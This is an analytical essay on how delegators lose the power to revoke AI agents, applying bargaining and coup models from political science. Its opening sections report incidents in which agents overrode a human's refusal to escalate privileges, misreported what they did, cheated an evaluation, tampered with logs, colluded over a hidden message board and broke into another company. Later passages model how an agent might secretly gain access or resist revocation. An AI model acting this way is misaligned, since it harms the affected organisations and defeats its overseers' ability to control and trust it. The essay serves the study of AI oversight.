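*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes what happened when a laboratory gave conflicting instructions to the main one of six AI agents it ran for its daily work. The agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, could run any command on the computer that the system's own permissions allowed. Its guidelines were to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking. No rule covered installing software.

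The agent recommended installing a new tool. A second agent, which reviewed the first agent's work, objected, and the lead researcher decided against installing it. The first agent acknowledged the decision. Six hours later, the researcher sent it an article about the same tool to discuss. During the discussion, the researcher told it in Spanish to continue, meaning that it should keep talking. The agent took this as approval and started installing the tool.

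Over the next several minutes, each time the agent met an obstacle, it tried something that required more authority. It installed 107 components, overwrote the list of its existing ones and changed software for the whole computer. The operating system blocked its last step, which needed administrator rights. Cuadros and Maiga think that if it had continued, it would probably have set up access to email, calendars and cloud services, none of which it had before.

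The researcher noticed after twelve minutes and told the agent to stop. It did, but the laboratory took much longer to find out what it had done. The reviewing agent found and removed one of the changes during a routine check about 18 hours after the incident. It missed the 107 components and the damaged list, which a detailed examination found only days later.

The agent's own account would not have helped, because without prompting it described the episode to its reviewer as an installation that failed for lack of a necessary component. It described a breach of the rules only in a structured interview afterwards.

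The cause of the behaviour is unclear. Cuadros and Maiga emphasise the article, which made installation sound easy and urgent, but the agent already favoured the tool and worked under contradictory guidelines. One of them also built the system and took part in the events. However, the sequence of actions comes from the computer's logs, and it closely resembles the pattern in the benchmarks, where agents met an error and then turned to a more powerful tool. In *SysAdmin*, the same model had treated a list of future tasks as permission to begin them.

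### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been evaluating the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they find and use security flaws. At OpenAI's request, three people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day.

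OpenAI had placed about 1,200 agents in separate test environments, but the agents first gained a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation in a post, writes that they developed a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. The Italian firm noze, citing the report in *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, writes that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the report with readers' comments, describes one agent that called the activity malicious and declined to take part.

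The agents also gained access to other people's systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that they reached Hugging Face's internal infrastructure, but that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the evaluation. OpenAI found that they had also used other organisations' publicly exposed credentials and targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) notes that an earlier OpenAI update had mentioned limited use of four accounts on outside services.

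The agents were looking for a way to pass the evaluation, and none of this required a desire for power. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. In trust-game terms, it was exploring its own option set, which was far larger than OpenAI had assumed.

#### How long did it take to notice?

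According to Greenblatt, OpenAI treats 7 to 13 July as the period of the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after that period ended, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face, the victim, had therefore noticed first and cut off that access before OpenAI, the delegator, knew it needed to be revoked.

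The delay looks longer when counted from the first signs of trouble. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

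Outsiders have had little chance to check this earlier period. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but that still leaves out May. The records are also imperfect evidence, since 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze's summary.

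When OpenAI found out, it acted to contain the agents. By then, Hugging Face had already closed off access on its side. Both companies appear to have regained control.

### How rare behaviour can lead to such events

In *Instrumental Choices*, agents broke a clear rule in about 2 per cent of runs when the official route was open. At Hugging Face, more than half of the agents on the message board joined the attack. These findings conflict less than they seem to.

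The first reason is the number of runs. If each run has the same independent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of them does so rises quickly:

| Chance per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 70% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 17.6% (the rate with the official route blocked) | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A benchmark of ordinary size can't rule out the rates in the first two rows. Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*, but it had only 168 runs. A model that takes the shortcut 1.8 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of never taking it in that many runs. A firm that ran such a model a thousand times a day would see it take the shortcut about 18 times a day.

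Real work is also more like the difficult versions of the tests than the easy ones. Permissions are missing and software breaks, and the laboratory's agent encountered such problems several times in twelve minutes. A deployed agent may keep trying for hours, whereas a benchmark usually ends after a few turns. Each further attempt is another chance to find a route nobody intended, and *SysAdmin* offers some evidence that long tasks are riskier.

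But repetition cannot explain the scale of the Hugging Face attack. If 1,200 independent agents each had a 2 per cent chance of attacking, about 24 would have done so, but about 700 did, so their choices were evidently not independent. Once a few agents had found a way to cheat, the others could read about it on the board and build on it. *Instrumental Choices* and *SysAdmin* test one agent at a time, so they can't measure this effect. OpenAI acknowledges that the attack also relied mainly on a highly capable model it used only for internal research. The agents were also taking a test that called for breaking into things, and an invoicing agent has less skill at that and less reason to do it.

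The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, making escalation look too common, because news reports cover the deployments that went wrong and omit the many that did not. The laboratory's agent had run for about two weeks with the same access before its one documented escalation. Without a count of uneventful days across many firms, nobody can estimate from these events how often agents acquire access in normal use.

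### Access gained and then withdrawn

The laboratory's agent stopped when a person told it to, and Hugging Face revoked the credentials that OpenAI was worried about. Both situations were recoverable. They show that agents can enlarge their options without permission, but not that the effects are irreversible.

These incidents also don't show that r is generally high. Incidents are reported only when somebody notices them, so an agent whose extra account nobody has found would not appear in these reports. The agents in these cases also seem to have been trying to complete a task, and they made little effort to keep their access afterwards. The attempts to tamper with logs at OpenAI come closest to an exception. An agent trying to keep its access could do a great deal in a week, and the earlier worked example showed that detection can come too late.

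## When does a delegator who is losing the power to revoke act early?

A delegator that expects r to fall can revoke before anything has gone wrong. In the earlier example of a known decline, the delegator refused to start, but the trustee could not bargain. A trustee that would lose its position through early revocation has good reason to offer better terms now or promise restraint later. Political scientists have studied the same problem between countries, where a declining state must decide whether to attack a rising one or accept its promises.

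### Promises that the rising side can break

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell looks for a reason states might fail to agree on one even when each knows the other's strength and resolve. Many theorists had argued that states fight because each side hides these, but Powell doubts that this explains wars that last for years, since enemies learn a great deal about each other by fighting.

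He answers that states cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose a rising state offers its neighbour most of a disputed territory for the next twenty years in return for peace. In five years it may be strong enough to take the territory back, and no court could stop it. The neighbour knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. The rising state would gladly bind itself to the deal if it could, because war would harm it too.

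In an earlier paper, Powell traced several conflicts inside countries to the same problem. One is a civil war that begins when a government is temporarily weak. The rebels would accept peace if the government shared control of a region for years, but it will probably recover soon and take that control back, so they fight while it is weak. In a nonviolent example, a political party that rarely wins office may use a brief spell in power to surround its policies with procedures that make them hard to repeal. These procedures also make the policies hard to adapt to new circumstances, but the party accepts this because it expects its opponents to govern most of the time and doesn't trust them to leave its policies alone.

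An agent's promises have the same weakness. The agent might accept a rule that lets the firm close the agent's accounts at any time, but the rule protects the firm only while the firm can enforce it. A firm can sue a human supplier but not its agent, and the agent cannot sue the firm unless AI systems gain legal rights.

### The condition for early revocation

A simplified version of Powell's argument shows how large a decline has to be for the declining side to act early. Two sides divide one unit of benefit in each period, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the benefits from all periods are worth 10 in total. If the declining side starts a conflict now, it wins everything with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. The conflict reduces its payoff by c per period and the rising side's by d per period. Fighting now is therefore worth 10(p − c) to the declining side.

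If it waits, the most it can receive in this period is the whole unit. From the next period on, its chance of winning is only p′. The rising side could then secure 10(1 − p′ − d) by fighting, and will not settle for less. That leaves the declining side with at most 10(p′ + d) from then on, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 9(p′ + d) today. Conflict now is unavoidable if

10(p − c) > 1 + 9(p′ + d), or p − c > 0.1 + 0.9(p′ + d).

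Suppose the declining side's chance of winning a conflict is p = 0.8 now and will soon fall to p′, and a conflict costs the two sides c and d, both 0.05. The declining side then acts early if p′ is below about 0.67. The two sides can still strike a bargain if its chance is about to fall to 0.7, but not if it is about to fall to 0.6, even if the rising side hands over everything for a period. When both sides are extremely patient, the declining side acts early if p − p′ > c + d, meaning that its chance falls by more than the combined cost of a conflict.

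Each term has a counterpart in a delegation:

| Term | Between states | In a delegation |
|---|---|---|
| The unit of benefit | Territory | The value of the work and control over how the trustee does it |
| p | Chance that the declining state wins a war now | Chance that revocation works now |
| p′ | Chance that it wins a later war | Chance that revocation works later |
| c | The declining state's cost of war | What the delegator loses by revoking, including work it must now get done some other way |
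| d | The rising state's cost of war | What the trustee loses if the delegator tries to revoke |
| Conflict now | Preventive war | Pre-emptive revocation |

Here p is the current value of r, on the assumption that a pre-emptive revocation is no more likely to work than one after an abuse. Changing one number at a time moves the threshold a good deal:

| Change to the example | The delegator revokes early if p′ is below |
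|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Revocation works with probability 0.95 now, up from 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Revocation costs the delegator 0.3, up from 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Revocation costs the trustee 0.3, up from 0.05 | 0.42 |
| The discount factor is 0.5, down from 0.9 | 0.45 |

A firm that relies heavily on its agent has a high c, so it will tolerate a much steeper loss of control before it acts. A trustee with more to lose from a conflict will accept a smaller share later, which leaves more for the delegator and gives it a reason to wait.

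#### Moving first

Powell shows that the same condition also applies when neither side is growing stronger but whoever strikes first has an advantage. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so loses some of its own power. When fighting destroys a tenth of the benefits and both sides are very patient, no agreement can hold if attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points.

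A firm may face this choice when it becomes suspicious of its agent. If it announces a review of the agent's access, the agent has time to copy a password. If revocation works much better without warning, the firm has a reason to revoke access before investigating.

#### Slow declines

The condition compares one period with the next, but a slow decline can also rule out peace if it lasts. Suppose the delegator's chance of success starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.06 per period, reaching 0.5 after five periods. No single step is large enough to meet the condition, but by the end the trustee could secure 4.5 by fighting, worth about 2.66 today. Even if the delegator received everything until then, peace would be worth at most 7.34 to it, less than the 7.5 from revoking now. So the two cannot stay at peace until the decline ends, although the calculation doesn't show in which period conflict will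 start.

The margin is narrow, since a fall of 0.05 per period would pass the same test. But a firm that checks only whether each month's change is tolerable could miss the point when it should act.

### Does a longer future make conflict more likely?

In the repeated trust game, patience helped sustain trust, because a trustee that cared about later rounds had more to lose by abusing it. When power is shifting, patience makes the delegator more likely to revoke early. With a discount factor of 0.25 or less, the delegator in the example would never revoke early, however far p′ fell, because one good period now would outweigh everything it could lose later.

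Tingley tested this prediction in a laboratory in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). One player offered another a share of a sum of money. If the second player rejected the offer, a lottery gave one of them the whole sum in that round and every later one, and both paid a fifth of it. Both players knew that the player making the offers had a 30 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and 70 per cent from the second round on. Each round had a 30 per cent chance of leading to another in one group of 36 people, and a 70 per cent chance in a second group of 36.

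In theory, the declining player should reject every first-round offer when the game is likely to continue, but accept any offer of at least 73 per cent of the money when it is likely to end. Once participants had some experience of the game, they rejected 63 per cent of first-round offers when it was likely to continue and 51 per cent when it was likely to end. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08, one-tailed). Among offers of at least half the money, the rejection rates were 61 and 45 per cent, a significant difference.

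The direction of the effect fits the theory, but the levels fit poorly. Players in the group with the shorter future should have agreed in the first round, but about half the time they did not. Low offers explain part of this. The average offer in that group was 63 per cent of the money, which a player who cared only about payoffs would have rejected. Tingley also kept the size of the shift constant, so the experiment supports the claim that a longer future leads to more conflict but does not show how large a decline people will tolerate. If the result carries over to delegation, a firm has little reason to revoke early when it hires an agent for a single job, and more reason when it expects to rely on the agent for years.

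### When each concession shifts power

So far, the delegator's power has declined for outside reasons, but often the delegator causes the decline by granting the trustee more access. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) studies two states that bargain over territory, where the state with more territory is more likely to win a war. In each period, one state proposes a new division, and the other either fights or accepts it and becomes weaker in the next period.

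Fearon proves that if a small transfer of territory changes the odds only slightly, the second state never fights at the outset, before it has given anything away. In each period, the first state demands just little enough that the second would rather concede than fight. Taking what one wants in steps too small to fight over is called "salami tactics".

How far the slicing goes depends on how much each slice changes the odds of winning a war. The table applies Fearon's formulas to two states that start with half the territory each. The discount factor is 0.9, and a war would cost the second state as much as the whole territory yields in one period.

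| Effect of one more percentage point of territory on the first state's chance of winning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Half a point | The demands get smaller, and the division approaches 70 to 30 |
| One point | The first state gains one point per period and has everything by period 50 |
| Two points | The first state gains half a point in period 1, holds 74 per cent in period 24 and has everything by period 26 |

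In the first case, the second state becomes more willing to fight as it gives up territory, because its chance of winning falls more slowly than its territory. It ends up worse off but survives. In the last case, each loss weakens it so much that it has even less reason to resist the next one. If the first state had begun with less than 40 per cent in that case, it would have been the one to lose nearly everything, even though it makes all the proposals.

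Now suppose the territory is access to a firm's systems, and the agent asks for one more permission at a time. The firm either grants each request or tries to revoke everything. Permission to read another product catalogue hardly affects the firm's chance of revoking successfully, so a long series of such requests can end in a stable arrangement. But if each permission makes the agent noticeably harder to remove, the firm may keep granting them until it can no longer revoke any. This can happen without any deception or abuse of trust, because at each step the firm correctly judges that granting the request is no worse than trying to revoke everything.

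The firm's foresight slows this process. If access had no effect on power, the second state in the table would concede ten percentage points at once and then stop. Because access does affect power, the state in the middle case concedes only one point per period. It takes ten periods to concede the same amount, but it continues conceding after that.

#### Concessions that cannot be small

The peaceful result fails if a small concession changes the odds abruptly. Fearon's example is a river or mountain range that gives a great military advantage to whichever state controls both sides. If one state is strong enough to go to war for the crossing, a sufficiently patient defender will fight rather than give it up. The same can happen when the parties cannot divide the disputed object into small enough pieces.

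In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump in the odds of winning can lead to war. Powell points out that this is because war causes a one-time loss, which becomes negligible compared with benefits that continue forever. If war instead destroys a tenth of all future benefits, a jump is sure to cause war only if it is about 11 percentage points or more.

A single computer permission, such as the right to register new accounts or to block an administrator, can change r far more than fifty rights to read files. The theory suggests that a far-sighted delegator will grant many minor permissions and then refuse a major one. It needs to revoke the whole delegation only if it expects the trustee to take the major permission anyway.

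Fearon also finds that, when very patient states cannot divide territory finely, war comes at moderate imbalances of power. When two states are roughly equal, neither would gain by starting a war. When one is very weak, it has too little chance of winning, and its rival already has nearly everything. A firm that has no open conflict with its agent might therefore have almost complete control, or almost none.

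### Bargaining over the shift itself

A rising state whose future strength frightens its neighbour could give up some of that strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, adds this possibility to the standard model by letting each offer divide both the territory and the military resources that decide who would win a war. He proves that all equilibria are then peaceful, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. A state that hands over its weapons now doesn't have to promise future restraint, because it will lack the means to exploit its neighbour.

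States have made such bargains. In 1922, five naval powers, including the United States, Britain and Japan, agreed at Washington to limit their fleets and to destroy 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Britain had feared that the growing American navy would overtake its own. After the Second World War, France and West Germany helped place coal and steel, which were needed for rearmament, under a joint authority that could spot early signs of a buildup. Chadefaux suspects that similar restraint is more common than the record shows, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may never start building the ships.

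In the numerical example, the trustee could keep some of its gains. If a new permission was about to reduce p′ to 0.6, limiting the permission so that p′ stayed at 0.7 would make a bargain possible. Requiring an administrator's approval before the agent could register accounts might keep p′ at that level.

Chadefaux also explains why such bargains fail, and most of the obstacles have counterparts in a delegation. Some sources of power are hard to divide, such as a state's first nuclear weapon. Others are valuable for their own sake. China's economic growth can pay for an army, but China might not be willing to slow it just to reassure its neighbours. Similarly, the skill that makes an agent good at writing software also helps it to hide an account, so a firm may be unable to remove the danger without losing much of what it wanted from the agent.

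A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour may become weaker against another. Similarly, a firm that restricts its agent could fall behind a competitor that doesn't. A new leader may abandon a predecessor's agreement, just as a supplier may replace the model behind an agent with one that behaves differently.

The two sides may also value the future differently. Chadefaux shows that this can cause war even in Fearon's setting, where slicing otherwise prevents it. The risk arises when the declining side is patient and the rising side is impatient. The declining side wants a large concession now to make up for its later weakness, but the rising side cares too little about later gains to make one. A firm that plans years ahead and an agent that cares only about finishing today's task would be an extreme case, because the agent would gain nothing by giving up access today to keep its position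 next year.

### Shifts that the delegator cannot see

To bargain over power, each side must know how much the other has. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, although many models attribute them to economic growth. If the investment is fully visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the investment can't be detected in time, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and finish before its rival can act. The rival expects this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state has armed.

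An agent that secretly registers an account is making the same kind of investment. As in the earlier worked example, the risk of detection may deter it. Under Debs and Monteiro's argument, trustees that have done nothing wrong are also at risk. With the payoffs in that example, a delegator that might lose the power to revoke tomorrow should revoke today once it believes there is a 24 per cent chance that the trustee is disloyal and about to escape. If its estimates are accurate, about three in four of the trustees it removes at that level of suspicion will be innocent.

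Both sides would therefore gain if the delegator could see what the trustee was doing, but constant watching takes resources. Powell describes a state that can deter an attack for ever but may prefer war because deterrence is so expensive. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A delegator could similarly revoke even if r were not falling, because keeping r high had come to take more resources than the trustee's work was worth.

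### How an AI agent differs from a rising state

A delegator usually has more control over its trustee's power than one state has over another's. Britain had to negotiate for a smaller American navy, but a firm can remove a permission, restore an earlier version of its agent or buy a different one without the agent's consent. The firm can therefore often get the result of Chadefaux's bargain without bargaining. This advantage lasts only while the firm's instructions still take effect, and it doesn't cover access the agent has obtained elsewhere.

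The theory also assumes that the rising side wants the benefits for itself. In the condition above, the trustee insists on receiving as much as it could win by force. An agent that valued neither its own continuation nor anything it could seize would insist on nothing, so in the theory the delegator would have no reason to fear its growing strength. But an agent that doesn't value its own survival can still resist revocation, either for the sake of its task or because it doubts that the order to stop is genuine, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in *SysAdmin*.

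War is expensive even for the winner, while closing an account may take a firm one afternoon. With p at 1, c at zero and d at 0.05, the condition for early revocation holds whenever p′ is below 0.95. Low values of c and d therefore make early revocation more likely, but also much less harmful. The firm can suspend the agent, repair whatever was weakening its control and then delegate again, whereas a defeated state in these models never returns. This works best early on, because c rises and p often falls as the firm lets staff go and moves more of its work to the agent.

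Revocation may also harm the person who has to order it much more than it harms the organisation. Powell describes leaders who take their country to war because peace would make them more likely to lose office, even though the country would be better off with a settlement. In a firm, a similar bias could delay action instead. A manager whose department depends on the agent might put off revocation because the department would shrink, even though the firm would gain.

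Finally, most of these models assume that the declining side knows its current and future strength. Generals can estimate theirs partly by counting ships, but a firm that has never tried to shut its agent out may have little idea what p is, and so no way to tell whether p has begun to fall.

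## How have human trustees outgrown those who could remove them?

A dictator's allies, like a firm that has never tried to shut out its agent, can't be sure they still have the power to remove him, and a wrong guess would harm them far more than it would harm the firm. They helped him into power and could once have removed him, but many dictators have become stronger than everyone around them. Generals and employees sometimes also become too powerful to remove, though an employer may give up its power on purpose.

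### How a dictator escapes his allies

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator and the ruling coalition whose backing he needs. The coalition is the delegator and the dictator is the trustee. They share power, but only the threat of violence protects either side's share.

In each round, the dictator first decides whether to take more power at the coalition's expense, perhaps by giving a cousin command of the troops in the capital. The coalition then sees imperfect evidence of what he did and decides whether to stage a coup. If it does nothing, or the coup fails, the dictator begins the next round stronger and the next coup is less likely to succeed. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, argue that the dictator's rise is possible because his supporters cannot fully observe him and the two sides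 cannot make binding promises.

Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the coalition can still credibly threaten a coup, and established once it no longer can.

An invented example shows how a dictator whom the coalition could remove becomes established. Sharing power with an honest dictator is worth 10 to the coalition. A successful coup restores that payoff, while a failed one leaves the plotters with nothing. Under an established dictator, the coalition gets 3. Each time the dictator tries to take more power, the coalition has a 50% chance of getting clear proof of the attempt. Each successful attempt lowers the chance that a coup will work by 20 percentage points.

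| Earlier successes | Chance that a coup works | How sure the coalition must be that he has taken more power | Chance that the next attempt ends his rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 38% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 86% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | No proof is enough | 0% |

The third column comes from comparing a coup with waiting. At the start, a coup is worth 8. Waiting is worth 10 if the dictator is honest, but only 4.75 if he has just taken power and will keep taking it. A coup is therefore better once the coalition is more than 38 per cent sure that he has taken power. After two successes, it needs to be 86 per cent sure. So a suspicion strong enough to justify a coup in the first year may not justify one in the fifth, although the dictator is much more dangerous by then. After three successes, a coup is worth only 2 and the coalition keeps 3 by submitting, so submitting is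 better even if everyone knows what he has done.

A dictator who makes all three attempts has about a one in three chance of surviving them. He would therefore start only if established rule was worth about three times as much to him as sharing power. After two successes, he has a four in five chance of surviving the last attempt, so established rule has to be worth only 1.25 times as much. A dictator who never planned to escape his allies' control, but gained some power by luck, might then find it worthwhile to take the rest.

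#### Do the records of dictators fit?

In Svolik's model, the risk of a coup is highest early on and falls as the dictator gains power, so many dictators should fall quickly while a few last for decades. Svolik argues that the theory explains the large variation in how long dictators stay in office and how concentrated their power becomes.

The threat of a coup is real. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites Svolik's finding that coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Gehlbach and colleagues report a later finding by Svolik that about two thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military.

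The pattern of tenures is weaker evidence that dictators grow stronger in office, because it could arise even if none of them did. Suppose that half of all dictators face a 30 per cent risk of removal every year and the other half a 5 per cent risk. The average risk is 17.5 per cent in the first year but only about 6 per cent in the eleventh, because most of the high-risk dictators have been removed by then. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to follow individual dictators and record what they took and when.

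Dictators don't always escape the control of those who could remove them. Svolik (2012) contrasts dictators who established personal rule for decades with countries, such as China at the time, where leaders changed regularly under settled rules. China later abolished its limit on presidential terms, in 2018. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter, introducing a set of studies on the concentration of power in one person, recommend treating it as a process that can happen under many kinds of government and need not end in one-man rule.

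Formal institutions can slow that process, but they depend on the same threat of rebellion. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that parties and legislatures help dictators and their allies share power, but only while the allies could credibly rebel. A council that meets every month may give its members a better view of the dictator's actions, but it won't restrain him if they can do nothing about what they see.

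### Why a strong coalition may fail to act

The example treated the coalition as one player, but a coup needs several people to take a risk together. Everyone in the coalition gains if the dictator falls, including those who took no part, while only the plotters suffer if the coup fails. Each member therefore has a reason to let the others take the risk, a problem economists call free riding.

Suppose the coalition has ten members and each one who joins the coup adds 8 percentage points to its chance of success. If all ten join, the coup succeeds 80 per cent of the time and is worth 8 to each. A member who stays out lowers the chance to 72 per cent but keeps 3 if the coup fails, so staying out is worth 8.04. The tenth member therefore stays out. The ninth then has a stronger reason to stay out, and so on down to the first. Nobody joins, and everyone ends up with 3.

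If two members each add 40 points instead, both join. The coalition is just as strong, but now a member who stays out halves the chance of success.

Members of a regime may also fail to act against a dictator when all of them are willing. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that they may want such different things that they cannot agree on when or how to move against him, even where he shares a great deal of power with them. Counting the people who could resist him therefore overstates how constrained he is.

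The people who could remove a trustee may also fear each other. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu and others in which any group that is stronger than the rest can eliminate them, but the survivors cannot promise to spare one another afterwards. Consider four people with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. Together the three weaker ones have 12, so they can eliminate the strongest. They are then safe from each other, because none of them can defeat the other two alone, and the weaker member of any pair would not help eliminate the third, since the stronger member could then eliminate the weaker.

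If a fifth person with a strength of 20 joins, the other four have a combined strength of 22 and could eliminate him. But the one with 10 would be eliminated next, so he refuses to take part, and without him the others have only 12. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that this resembles the Soviet leadership under Stalin. Stalin's security chief, Lavrentii Beria, was the second strongest, and the rest of the leadership eliminated him after Stalin died.

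### Guards who are strong enough to take over

A government that faces enemies needs an army, and an army that can defeat those enemies may also be able to overthrow the government. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. The ruler is the delegator and the general is the trustee. The usual conclusion is that a worse outside threat requires a stronger army and so increases the risk of a coup.

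McMahon and Slantchev think this conclusion overlooks that the enemy is still there after a coup, and the general now has to defeat it himself. When soldiers overthrew the government of Mali in March 2012, for example, the country still faced a rebellion by Tuareg fighters.

In their model, the ruler chooses a general and gives him resources, and the general then stays loyal or stages a coup. After that, whoever is in power faces a threat of size T. An army's strength, s, is its resources multiplied by the general's competence. It defeats the threat with probability s/(s + T) and the ruler's own guards, whose strength is 1, with probability s/(s + 1). The general receives 1 if he ends up ruling, b if he stays loyal and survives, and 0 if he is defeated. A coup costs him c whether or not it works. He rebels if

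s/(s + T) × [s/(s + 1) − b] > c.

A larger T makes the left side smaller, so a serious threat makes the general more loyal. The table applies their formulas to the values they use for their graphs, with b at 0.25, c at 0.3 and a general 16 times as competent as the ruler.

| | Small threat (T = 1) | Large threat (T = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Army strength that suits the threat, given its cost | 3 | 4 |
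| Greatest strength at which the general stays loyal | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Strength the ruler provides | 2.2 | 4 |
| Chance of defeating the threat | 69% | 50% |

The ruler can give the general everything he needs against the large threat. She has to give him less than he needs against the small one, which leaves the country slightly less safe. No coup occurs in either case. McMahon and Slantchev cite two real examples: Saddam Hussein, who relaxed his controls on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran, and Muammar Qaddafi, who faced only moderate threats for most of his rule and deliberately kept the Libyan army weak.

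They also dispute the common view that rulers do better with incompetent generals. Competence and resources both make an army stronger, but the ruler pays only for resources. She does best to choose the most competent general she can find, preferably from a group that already benefits from her rule, and give him fewer resources.

Coups become possible again in the model when only the general knows how large the threat is, though this knowledge is also one reason to employ him. If the ruler gives the general a strength of 2.2 and the threat is large, the chance of defeating it is 35 per cent instead of 50. If she gives him nearly 4 and the threat is small, he rebels and has almost an 80 per cent chance of winning. With these numbers, she should give him the larger strength only if she is at least 96 per cent sure that the threat is large.

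Other studies have found that coups are less likely during wars and international crises, which is consistent with the model. But McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge other possible explanations, such as the army being too busy fighting to stage a coup. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds a second kind of disloyalty, in which soldiers decline to defend the ruler against an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so an outside threat gives their soldiers much less reason to be loyal.

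The reassuring result also depends on the ruler's control over the general's resources. Against the small threat, the general is loyal because the ruler limits his strength to 2.2. He would rebel if he could secretly recruit enough men to raise it to 3. He cannot do this in the model, whereas Svolik's dictator gains power by his own acts.

### Who really decides in a firm?

Employees often come to control decisions that someone else has the right to make. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have limited control over a company's directors, and top managers often approve whatever their divisions propose.

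In their model, a manager and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The manager succeeds with probability E and then chooses the project she prefers. If she fails, she can still overrule the subordinate, but she approves his proposal because she might pick something worse herself. The subordinate succeeds with probability e, so he has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases.

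Suppose the subordinate is informed 90 per cent of the time and his favourite project gives the manager 70 per cent of what hers would. If she is informed 60 per cent of the time, he effectively decides in 36 per cent of cases, and she gets 85 per cent of the most she could get, before counting the effort of finding out. If other work reduces her chance of being informed to 20 per cent, she keeps the same formal authority, but he effectively decides in 72 per cent of cases and she gets 70 per cent of the most she could get.

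A manager may accept this because subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect to get their way. Aghion and Tirole find that, in one sense, the best organisations always overload their managers. Urgent decisions also increase the subordinate's real authority, because they leave no time for a proper investigation. Having several superiors has the same effect, because each gains only part of the benefit of intervening, like the members of the coalition above.

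The manager can in principle recover her control by learning more. This becomes harder if she forgets how to judge the projects, or if the people who could have taught her leave. The model doesn't cover this, since in it becoming informed is equally difficult however long she has relied on her subordinate.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that bosses only lend decision rights to their subordinates. A boss can promise not to overrule a subordinate, but no court will hold her to it. The promise lasts only while she values the relationship more than what she could gain by breaking it. To transfer a decision right permanently, the firm has to do something like sell the division. Aghion and Tirole, by contrast, allow for contracts that give an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision.

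### When the delegator gives up power on purpose

An owner who only lends authority may still find it unwise to take it back. Li, Matouschek and Powell (2014) study a repeated trust game between an owner and an employee in *The Burden of Past Promises*, a draft of a paper they later published. In each period, the owner either picks a safe project herself or lets the employee choose. The employee has a favourite project that he can always pick. The owner's favourite is available only some of the time, and only the employee can see when. If he picks his own favourite, she can't tell whether he betrayed her or had no choice. She also can't pay him for good decisions.

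Suppose the safe project gives the owner and the employee 4 each per period. Each person's favourite project gives that person 10 and the other 1, and the owner's favourite is available 60 per cent of the time. If the employee picks her favourite whenever he can and his own otherwise, she receives 6.4 on average and he receives 4.6. But each time he picks hers, he gives up the 9 more that his own would have given him, so he needs to expect something in return.

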